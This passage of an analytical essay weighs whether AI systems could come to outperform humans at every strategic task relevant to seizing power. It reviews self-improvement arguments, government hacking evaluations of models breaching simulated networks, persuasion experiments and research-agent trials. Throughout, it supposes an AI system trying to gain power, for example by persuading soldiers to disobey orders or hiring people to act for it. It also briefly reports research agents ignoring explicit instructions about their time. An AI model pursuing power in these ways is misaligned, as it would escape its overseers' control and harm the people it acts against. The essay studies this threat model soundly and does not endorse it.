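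Chalmers's main evidence for proportional gains is the example of Alan Turing, the computing pioneer. He says the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy improvements. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. If G is design ability, the confusion disappears, but the example no longer supports the first premise. As Thorstad points out, it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small.

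Thorstad argues more generally that good ideas become harder to find, just as fishing gets harder once the easy fish are gone. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. If AI research is similar, a system with twice as much G as its predecessor may not be able to create successors with twice as much G as its predecessor could, and strict tracking fails.

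Ideas can get harder to find without slowing growth, though, because a better machine also does more research. Suppose G is the amount of AI research a system does per month, and each doubling of G requires k times as much research as the previous one. After a doubling, the machine works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes k/2 times as long. If the first takes a year:

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last (k) | Months for the first four doublings |
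|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 3 times | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but growth slows only in the last row. If each generation has the same amount of time to work, G strictly tracks G′ as long as k is at most 2.

One of Thorstad's examples gives a k well below that. He reports that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, while chip capacity kept doubling about every two years. That makes about 21.5 doublings, so on average each needed about 14% more research than the last, or k ≈ 1.14. This shows that a large fall in research productivity need not prevent runaway growth, though it isn't an estimate of k for AI, since a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much AI research. Thorstad could reasonably answer that k may rise later, as it seems to be doing for chips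 now that transistors are approaching the size of atoms.

His point about bottlenecks raises a separate problem. If we can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. "AI design" is a coarse task that combines writing code, running experiments and getting chips made. Suppose a system is a thousand times as fast as humans at nine-tenths of this work and barely faster at the rest. It strictly dominates them on speed at every part of AI design, yet does the whole job less than ten times as fast. So even a very large lead in most areas may add little to G.

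Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance, including in chess and Go ratings. That contrast depends partly on the scale. In the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much as that opponent. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. Thorstad invites defenders of runaway growth to suggest a measure that has grown exponentially. These odds are one such measure, but winning at chess is weak evidence of an ability to design AI, so he is right to ask which measure they mean and why growth on it would matter.

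### From one capacity to every strategic task

G could explode without increasing any of the capacities we care about. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. Programming ability, for example, might grow without any gain in the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace. Similarly, engineers used precise lathes to make more precise ones, until the lathes could work to tolerances far beyond the human hand, but they didn't get better at anything else.

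Chalmers suggests two ways to weaken the requirement. The capacities need to rise together only in some type of system that we or our successors can build, not in all possible systems. And G could rise with the capacity to *create* systems with H, rather than with H itself. Being good at design probably doesn't make a system happy, he says, but it might help the system create happy ones. A system that is bad at long-range planning might be able to build a good planner, though it would also have to choose to do so. He considers the strength of these correlations an open question that evidence from actual systems can help answer.

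The danger premise requires H to cover every strategically relevant task. Suppose G loosely tracks performance on each of them. Then each task i has a level xᵢ of G above which systems outperform the best human groups at that task. Let x* be the highest of these levels. Any system with G above x* strictly dominates those groups. But if G fails to track even one task, x* may not exist.

This also shows that G doesn't have to grow without limit. If x* is 112, the machine that scores 115 passes it, even though its successors never reach 120. If x* is 125, no machine in the series reaches it. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson and a co-author, defends both a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis that AI research by AI leads to rapid progress. It also argues that the weak version is much easier to support and, for AI safety, nearly as worrying. The claim about safety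 is plausible if a modest rise in G is enough to reach x*.

So an order is enough to say that the growth premise starts with a system that designs AI better than the people who built it, and has to end with one that outperforms humans at every strategic task. But an order isn't enough to show that the first leads to the second, because that depends on how large the gains in AI design are, how quickly they shrink, and how much further G has to rise. Each of these requires a scale for that one ability.

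## On which strategic tasks do current AI systems outperform humans?

Real AI systems look more like System B than the invented System A, which beats humans at all four tasks on its list. Researchers call their profiles "jagged", meaning far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others, in a pattern that would be odd in a person. The word caught on after *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. In their experiment, an AI model improved management consultants' work on some tasks but made it worse on another that looked about as hard.

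### A profile in ten domains

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, drew up such a profile for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5. They count an AI system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take these abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of cognitive testing.

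Their framework has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total and split into narrower abilities. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth 2% each. An evaluator gives the model tasks like those in tests for people and judges by hand which ones it can do.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
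| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 dominates GPT-4, though not strictly, because they tie in three domains. GPT-5 also does at least as well as GPT-4 on each of the 47 narrower scored abilities within the domains. It therefore has the higher total under any positive weights, and the equal weighting affects only the size of the totals. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

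The framework can't show that a model dominates people, though. A model gets full marks in a domain once it matches a highly proficient adult, and its score can't rise any further. GPT-5 would get the same 10% for mathematics whether it were only as good as a strong student or far better than any mathematician. The scores therefore show that GPT-5 falls short of such an adult in eight domains, but they can't show that it is ahead in the other two.

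In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a method that doesn't have this ceiling. According to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, they also list ten faculties, including reasoning, learning, attention and social cognition. They would compare a model on each one with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. To count as AGI, the model would have to reach at least the human median on all ten. This tests for weak dominance over the median adult without combining the results into a total score.

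DeepMind's proposal to test AI systems on ten faculties is still mainly a plan. Tests for five of the faculties were so weak that DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for better ones. Passing wouldn't show that a system was dangerous, because matching the median adult is a low standard, and neither DeepMind's list nor the list of ten by Hendrycks and colleagues includes hacking or making money. Hendrycks and colleagues treat an AI that can attack power grids and financial systems as a separate category, which could arrive before or after AGI.

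### Working around a weakness

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, yet people use such models on large projects because the models can take in a lot of text at once, such as all the code for a program, and so have less need to remember it. Similarly, a model that gets facts wrong can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they give a brittle illusion of general ability, use a lot of computing, and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

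However, a workaround that succeeds should count as part of what a system can do, because we defined a capability as performance under stated conditions, including tools. A system with a poor memory, for example, can still complete a task by keeping notes. But the workaround has to last as long as the task does, and notes that are enough for an afternoon of hacking may fail during a two-year campaign.

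A model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the software that connects it to a task. ARC-AGI-3, which Kahn describes, puts an AI agent in an unfamiliar environment where it must explore, work out its goals and keep learning over many steps. People can solve all the environments, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, the best advanced model scored about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

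The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models with one another, but 99.9% seems more relevant to what the system can do with good support. GPT-5 scored zero on the closely related ability to infer unstated rules from feedback, so on either figure the table for GPT-5 is out of date as a guide to the best models. Even 99.9% isn't a lead over humans, because people can already complete the test.

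### Hacking

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI systems can break into them. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has four subnets and about 20 computers, and a full attack takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10.

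AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack. Even for its suite of smaller hacking tasks, AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third and relied on expert estimates for the rest. So the result shows that the model can take over a small, weakly defended network, but not how it compares with a person.

The same problem affects Zero Energy, a harder network described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which has stronger security and no way in planted by its designers. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had spent five months building the network. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity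 test* (2026) notes that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first.

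These omissions matter for a claim about power because Bostrom's standard for a hacking superpower is being much better than the experts who defend computers, and the simulation had no such experts. Help Net Security quotes a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, who cautioned that the test doesn't prove a model could evade a capable security team. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" in a statement reported by The Jakarta Post.

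Direct comparisons with people exist, but they involve older or weaker systems. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared ten professionals with several AI agents, including a new one called ARTEMIS, on a live university network of about 8,000 computers. ARTEMIS found nine valid flaws and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than people did and struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface.

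Results from hacking contests need more careful interpretation because a contest may not include human competitors. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), the company Alias Robotics claims that its agent outperformed thousands of human teams and won several events in 2025. These included Neurogrid, where it captured 41 of 45 flags, the hidden pieces of data that prove a break-in. But *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes Neurogrid as a contest only for AI, so winning it isn't evidence that the agent outperforms people.

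At an August 2026 contest run by the training company Hack The Box, the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team (Help Net Security, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*). On the available evidence, AI is better at hacking than most professionals but worse than the best human team. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after the contest, so it is unclear where the strongest current model stands.

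### Persuasion

We have a much better comparison for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell volunteers which one they were chatting with, and measured each persuader's effect against a control group who chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

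| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies to argue for, did an average of eight hours' paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. This is close to a comparison with the best individuals, at least for this kind of conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each of 275 human persuaders separately, and none of the estimates exceeded the average for AI. The highest, for a debater who had received extra coaching, was about four points lower.

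AI was also ahead on all ten policies, and its lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups of volunteers examined.

Most of this advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI's replies about as short and slow as the debaters', its lead over coached debaters disappeared. These limits also reduced the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

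A lead that depends on typing speed should still count for written messages, because an AI system trying to gain power would have no reason to slow down. The advantage might be much smaller in a meeting where everyone gets five minutes to speak.

In the fourth experiment, volunteers talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

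These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable.

So AI is ahead at changing strangers' minds by text, and there is a strong case that it is ahead of even the best humans. Getting a soldier to disobey an order, or a rival company to share its computers, may be a different task. The experiments didn't include negotiators, politicians or experienced salespeople, and nobody spoke face to face or tried to persuade a friend. A £1 donation is also a much smaller request than any a system would need to make in order to take control.

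### AI research and mathematics

AI research matters most for the growth premise, and a single score would hide a sharp contrast in how AI performs at it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tabular data differs from the data a model has learned from. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and separate credit for experiments. It had to write a paper without seeing the original, and an author of the original then graded the agent's paper.

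The grades were 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections. But the agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Of the 11 collaborators the researchers had surveyed beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents showed poor judgement. One had set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours because of small, weak experiments. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that human graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the studies. They finished with more than half their credit unspent, so a larger budget alone probably wouldn't have helped.

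Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The human authors had also worked on these questions for months, while the AI had six days. Still, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

AI agents do better on narrower problems where a program can score each attempt automatically. Kirgis and colleagues cite several projects in which agents beat human experts, including one on making small language models train faster and another on using weaker models to train stronger ones. AI is ahead of human baselines on some well-defined optimisation problems but behind at deciding what is worth investigating, so whether it outperforms humans at "AI research" as a single task depends on how we weight these parts.

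AI companies report more progress, but their reports concern how much work they can hand over to AI, rather than whether it outperforms their staff. A company might hand over a task because AI does it cheaply and well enough, even if its staff would do it better. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people setting the priorities.

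Mathematics has the opposite problem, since AI scores are almost perfect but there is no human score to compare them with. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier. It also solved the one remaining problem in that tier that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. It is very unlikely that any one mathematician would do as well in the same time, but we can't infer from the percentage how a team of specialists would do. Solving a given problem also doesn't show skill at choosing which problem to work on, which is where the research agents failed.

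### People with AI tools

Testing whether AI makes people better at a task is different from testing whether it outperforms them. A chatbot that helps a novice succeed might still fail alone. An AI can also do better alone than with a person, because the person may hold it back.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* studied human teams who could use an AI assistant in a hacking contest, then tested autonomous agents on the same challenges, using models from the same family. The researchers concluded that people often limited the collaboration because they wrote poor prompts or lacked the necessary knowledge. So we can't assume that humans with AI tools will always beat the tools alone.

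The danger premise is about people who can use any tools they still trust, so it matters how much those tools help them. Help Net Security reports that 17 of the top 25 finishers in the Hack The Box contest worked with AI agents. Agents may help strong teams, or strong teams may just be quicker to adopt them.

The persuasion experiments provide better evidence because the same people took part before and after getting help. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters' estimated effect rose by one point, which could easily be chance, and they remained 4.1 points behind the AI. The tool only helped them train, however. Debaters who could consult an AI during the conversation might have matched it, since they could have copied its replies.

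### Planning and gaining resources over months

None of these tests measures long-range planning, the task where we imagined B was behind. There also seem to be no published comparisons between AI systems and people at building a coalition, running an organisation, or gathering money and allies over months or years. These are the skills of the chief executives, officers and statesmen Weinstein-Raun had in mind.

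Hendrycks and colleagues test planning, and GPT-5 gets full marks for it. However, their sample question is about arranging a 14-day trip to three European cities. Fitting the flights and dates together takes some planning, but no opponent is trying to disrupt the plan.

The research agents provide a little indirect evidence about strategic ability. Given six days to pursue one goal, they misjudged their time, ignored explicit instructions about how to spend it, and stuck with approaches that weren't working. An AI system trying to outmanoeuvre a government would need to do better. But an agent that is bad at choosing research projects might be better at business, where profits and losses provide clearer feedback.

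Most of the other evidence is opinion, not experiment. Kahn reports that an interviewer asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, when AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied that he thought we had already reached AGI in that sense, though he noted that the company wouldn't have to keep its value. Later in the same interview, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

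Nobody has a good test of whether AI systems outperform humans at running a company or campaign. By the time a two-year trial produced results, several newer models would have replaced the one tested. Each company or campaign would be a single data point, and its outcome would depend heavily on luck and starting resources. Simulations could be faster, but researchers would then have to show that success in them predicts success among real people.

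### The profile so far

Putting the results together gives a profile with leads, deficits and large gaps in the evidence:

| Task | Best result | Human comparison | AI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a simulated network without defenders | 12 successes in 12 runs (Mathur) | None | Unmeasured |
| Finding flaws in a live network | Second place (*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*) | Ten professionals | Ahead of nine, behind one |
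| Hacking contests | Fewer challenges solved than the best human team (Help Net Security) | Best human team | Behind in August 2026 |
| Hacking against an active security team | None | None | Unmeasured |
| Changing strangers' views by text | Lead of 4.6 points (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 56 elite debaters | Ahead |
| Raising small donations by text | Over three times the effect (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 18 professional canvassers | Ahead |
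| AI research with an automatic score | Wins on several problems (Kirgis and colleagues) | Human experts | Ahead on some |
| Open-ended AI research | Grades of 2 and 1 out of 6 (Kirgis and colleagues) | Standard of a leading conference | Behind |
| Difficult mathematics problems | 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier | No matching score | Unmeasured |
| Unfamiliar environments | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | People can solve all of them | Behind or about level |
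| Using graphical interfaces | A weakness of ARTEMIS (*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*) | Ten professionals | Behind in 2025 |
| Long-range planning, coalitions and resources | None | None | Unmeasured |

We don't know whether AI or humans are ahead in the rows marked "unmeasured", so neither advocates of the danger premise nor sceptics can count those rows as support. The gaps are a bigger problem for someone who claims that AI already has strict dominance, because that claim needs evidence for every row.

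No single system has been tested on all the rows, so none has been shown to be ahead on all of them. The results for the simulated network and mathematics come from OpenAI's GPT-6 models, the flaws in the live network from ARTEMIS, the donations from Claude Opus 4.6, and the research papers from Claude Opus 4.8. The best AI results therefore describe a composite of several systems, much as "the best humans" combines the best hacker with the best negotiator. The composite is less artificial for AI because one operator can run several models together, but a person or system still has to choose which model to use and how to combine their work.

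Even this composite falls short of strict dominance, because the agents tested on open-ended research did badly. If that task belongs on the list, the result is evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't strictly dominate humans, though the sample was small. It doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra does, because that model came out later and wasn't included in the research test or the persuasion experiments.

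## Will the uneven profile even out?

Someone who accepts the danger premise can grant that current AI systems fall short of strict dominance and still expect it within a few years. The profile wouldn't have to even out first, because a system achieves strict dominance once it passes the human level on its worst strategic task. A system that was a thousand times better than people at hacking, only slightly better at planning, and ahead on every other strategic task would be extremely lopsided but would still strictly dominate them.

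### Waiting for the weakest task

Suppose an AI system's capabilities on four tasks stand at 8, 4, 1 and 0.25 times the human level, and all of them double every year. ("Times the human level" could mean how much work of a fixed quality the system finishes in a day.)

| Years from now | Hacking | Persuasion | Research | Long-range planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
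| 2 | 32 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 32 | 8 | 2 |

After two years the system matches humans at planning and is far better at the other three tasks, so it dominates them. It strictly dominates them as soon as it is also better at planning.

More generally, if AI performance on a task is r times the human level, with r below 1, and doubles every d years, it will reach parity after d × log₂(1/r) years. AI cannot be dominant until it reaches parity on the last task. If performance on planning doubled only every three years, this would take six years, and by then performance on the other tasks would be 512, 256 and 64 times the human level.

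In every row of the table, the figure for hacking is 32 times the figure for planning. The profile therefore never becomes more even in relative terms, yet AI still reaches dominance. It would never do so if planning stayed at 0.25 or levelled off at 0.9, however fast the other tasks improved. Because the figures are relative to people, AI would also never reach dominance if new tools improved human planning as fast as AI planning improved.

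The example relies on a scale that many tasks lack. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. This affects the margins in the table but not the dates, because the date when a system matches humans on a task depends only on how their performances rank.

If dominance comes late, an AI system will probably have wide leads over humans on most tasks by then. That partly answers the worry that a system could be only slightly better than humans at everything and pose little danger. But its lead on the last task where it overtook humans would still be narrow at first, and humans might be relying on that task.

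### Reasons to expect the gaps to close

Money is one reason to expect the profile to even out. Genewein and colleagues point out that as AI takes over more mental work, the tasks that still need people become bottlenecks, and the pressure to automate them grows. That pressure should extend to strategic tasks, since companies would pay a great deal for an AI that was good at business strategy or negotiation.

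Fixing one weakness may also improve many tasks at once. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick (2025) borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single technical or social problem that holds back a whole system. Poor long-term memory could be one, because it gets in the way of any job that lasts for months. Planning, research and management might all improve if developers solved it.

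The policy researcher Helen Toner describes a more ambitious version of this view in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, which holds that once AI can automate AI research, it can do the research needed to fix whatever it is bad at. She doubts this but doesn't rule it out. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, however, were good at engineering but bad at deciding what was worth pursuing. If AI is weak at that judgement, it can't rely on it to fix its other weaknesses. But it might be enough for people to supply the judgement and leave the engineering to agents.

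There is also a little direct evidence. Google DeepMind researchers Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how uneven a model is. For each task, they count how many standard deviations the model is above or below the human average. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of those scores across tasks, so a model that is equally far above or below people on everything gets zero. They work through an example with two of Google's models:

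| | Maths exam | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is less uneven, mainly because it scored 75% on the visual puzzles, up from 41%, compared with a human average of 64.2%. The ARC Prize Foundation has since verified a score of 97.5% for a later model, Claude Opus 5. But Morris and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration, and two tasks are too few to show a general trend.

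For dominance, the lower of the two scores is more informative than the index. That score rose from −1.02 to +0.47, so Gemini 3 Pro is ahead of the average person in the comparison groups on both tasks, even though its profile is still uneven. The index can also fall just because large leads are capped. Morris and colleagues suggest treating any lead of more than about three standard deviations as exactly three, to keep extreme scores from outweighing the rest. A system whose leads all exceeded that limit would count as perfectly even, however much they differed.

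### Reasons to expect them to last

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that AI systems are very unlikely to reproduce every human capacity, because their training data is limited and they are built so differently from brains. They call AI a "strange intelligence", meaning one whose strengths and weaknesses follow unfamiliar patterns. Their argument is a reason to expect some unevenness to remain however much is spent on AI.

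Researchers can, for example, alter a picture in ways that people can't see and make an image recognition program mistake one object for another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that such programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people don't notice. This finding counts against critics who took the mistakes to mean that the program understood nothing. The program reaches mostly the same answers as we do by a different method, so it fails on different pictures. People also misjudge some images, such as optical illusions.

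Schneider, drawing on savant systems, warns that if we wait for a humanlike AI as a sign that superintelligence is near, we may never see one. Many people expect AI to become roughly like a normal adult before surpassing us, but chatbots already exceed people in some ways and would have to be "dumbed down" to match us.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and expect people to keep outperforming machines at some things for as long as the two are built differently. Their argument doesn't establish that, because although a different design is a good reason to expect a differently shaped profile, that whole profile could still lie above ours. A pocket calculator works nothing like a brain, yet people haven't kept an advantage over it in any part of long division. The weaknesses Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention, everyday vision and manual dexterity, may also matter little for power if a system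 can hire people to see and handle things for it.

Toner's reasons are more specific. She names four differences between tasks that could keep AI capabilities uneven:

- *Checking the answer.* Developers can train a model intensively when a program can score each attempt, as in maths and coding. Nobody can score a business strategy until years later.
- *Context.* A programmer can paste a whole codebase into a model. One of Toner's colleagues manages grants through a set of clumsy university portals, with guidance that is partly out of date, and has to know whom to ask for an exception. Most of that isn't written down anywhere.
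- *Opponents.* A scientist using AI has no reason to trick it. Customers, hackers and enemy armies do.
- *Physical work.* Some laboratories can run experiments automatically, but others depend on people who build a part, see that it doesn't quite work and build another.

She adds that building a relationship with one person by text is much easier for AI than managing a video call full of people with different interests.

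These differences matter more for power than for most office work. Planning a campaign over several years and holding a coalition together are hard to score, depend on a lot of unwritten context, and involve opponents trying to make the plan fail. So the strategic tasks we have no measurements for are also the ones where progress should be slow if Toner is right.

But even if progress is slow, AI may surpass humans at most or all things in the long run, as Toner says explicitly. She compares the process to hot and cold fluids mixing. The temperature will eventually be the same throughout, but swirls and hot spots form along the way, and anyone living through the process would care about them. Her disagreement with people who expect the gaps to close is therefore mostly about when they will close and how much will have changed by then.

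### Staying uneven while getting ahead everywhere

Unevenness can last forever without preventing dominance. The economist Joshua Gans's model in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this, although he built it to study when people should adopt AI.

Gans represents tasks as points on a line. An AI model has the right answers at some points, scattered at random, and has to estimate the answers in between. For a task x in the gap between two known points a and b, the expected squared error is

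(x − a)(b − x)/(b − a).

The error is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length.

In this model, scaling up an AI means adding more known points. A new point can split a gap but can't lengthen one, so the error never rises on any task, and the larger model weakly dominates the smaller one. But the gaps stay as unequal as before, relative to their average length. Gans compares them to the spans of a bridge. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long ones. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the walk is still on the long ones. Gans thinks this helps explain why AI models still make surprising mistakes even as their test scores improve.

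To add humans to the model, we assume, unrealistically, that people have the same expected error on every task, and we choose units so that the AI is ahead throughout any gap shorter than 1. With λ known points per unit of length, a line 100 units long has about 100λ gaps. Gap lengths follow an exponential distribution, so each gap is longer than 1 with probability e^(−λ). The expected number of gaps in which humans are still ahead somewhere is therefore about 100λe^(−λ).

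| Known points per unit of length (λ) | Expected gaps where humans are still ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37 |
| 2 | 27 |
| 5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.05 |

The relative unevenness is the same in every row, but with ten points per unit there is less than a 5% chance that humans are ahead anywhere.

This depends on new points landing evenly along the line. Gans notes that coverage varies in practice, which can leave some regions hard even for very large models. If a region gets no new points, perhaps because nobody can collect data on it or score attempts at it, its gaps remain and humans stay ahead there.

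Gans's model also shows why a few remaining gaps could matter in a conflict. Its users meet tasks at random, yet they still spend more time in long gaps than the average gap length would suggest. An opponent would deliberately choose tasks in the middle of the longest gap.

### When the weakest task limits the whole

If humans stayed ahead at one task, would an enormous lead on the others make up for it? That depends on how the tasks combine. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, study an economy in which they combine badly. Their formula for total output Y from the amounts Y₁, …, Yₙ done of each task is

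Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + Yₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The number σ measures how easily more of one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes every task a "weak link": even with infinite amounts of all the others, output can't exceed the amount of the scarcest task. If σ is one half, the formula simplifies to

Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + … + 1/Yₙ).

We can apply this to the system whose capabilities stand at 8, 4, 1 and 0.25. Humans, at 1 on every task, produce 1/4 = 0.25. The AI produces 1/(0.125 + 0.25 + 1 + 4) ≈ 0.19. It is behind even though its average capability is 3.3 times the human level, because planning accounts for 4 of the 5.375 in the denominator. What happens next depends on planning:

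| Years from now | AI alone, all four tasks double | AI alone, planning stuck at 0.25 | Planning stuck, but humans do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 191 | 0.2499 | 0.999 |

If the AI's planning stops improving, the AI working alone never catches up with humans working alone, however good it becomes at everything else. If humans do the planning for it, output rises to almost four times the human level. For this reason, Toner expects such combinations of people and AI to remain useful for quite a long time. The AI in these combinations depends on its human planners.

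If the AI's performance on all four tasks keeps doubling, it passes the human total of 0.25 after about five months, well before it dominates at two years. So even in a weak-link model, a system can outproduce people while it is still worse than they are at some task, because a large lead on other tasks compensates a little.

The formula also shows how strong the incentive to improve the weakest task could be. A 10% improvement in planning raises the AI's present output by about 7%, while a 10% improvement in hacking raises it by 0.2%. So a weak task slows progress, but it also makes work on that task more worthwhile.

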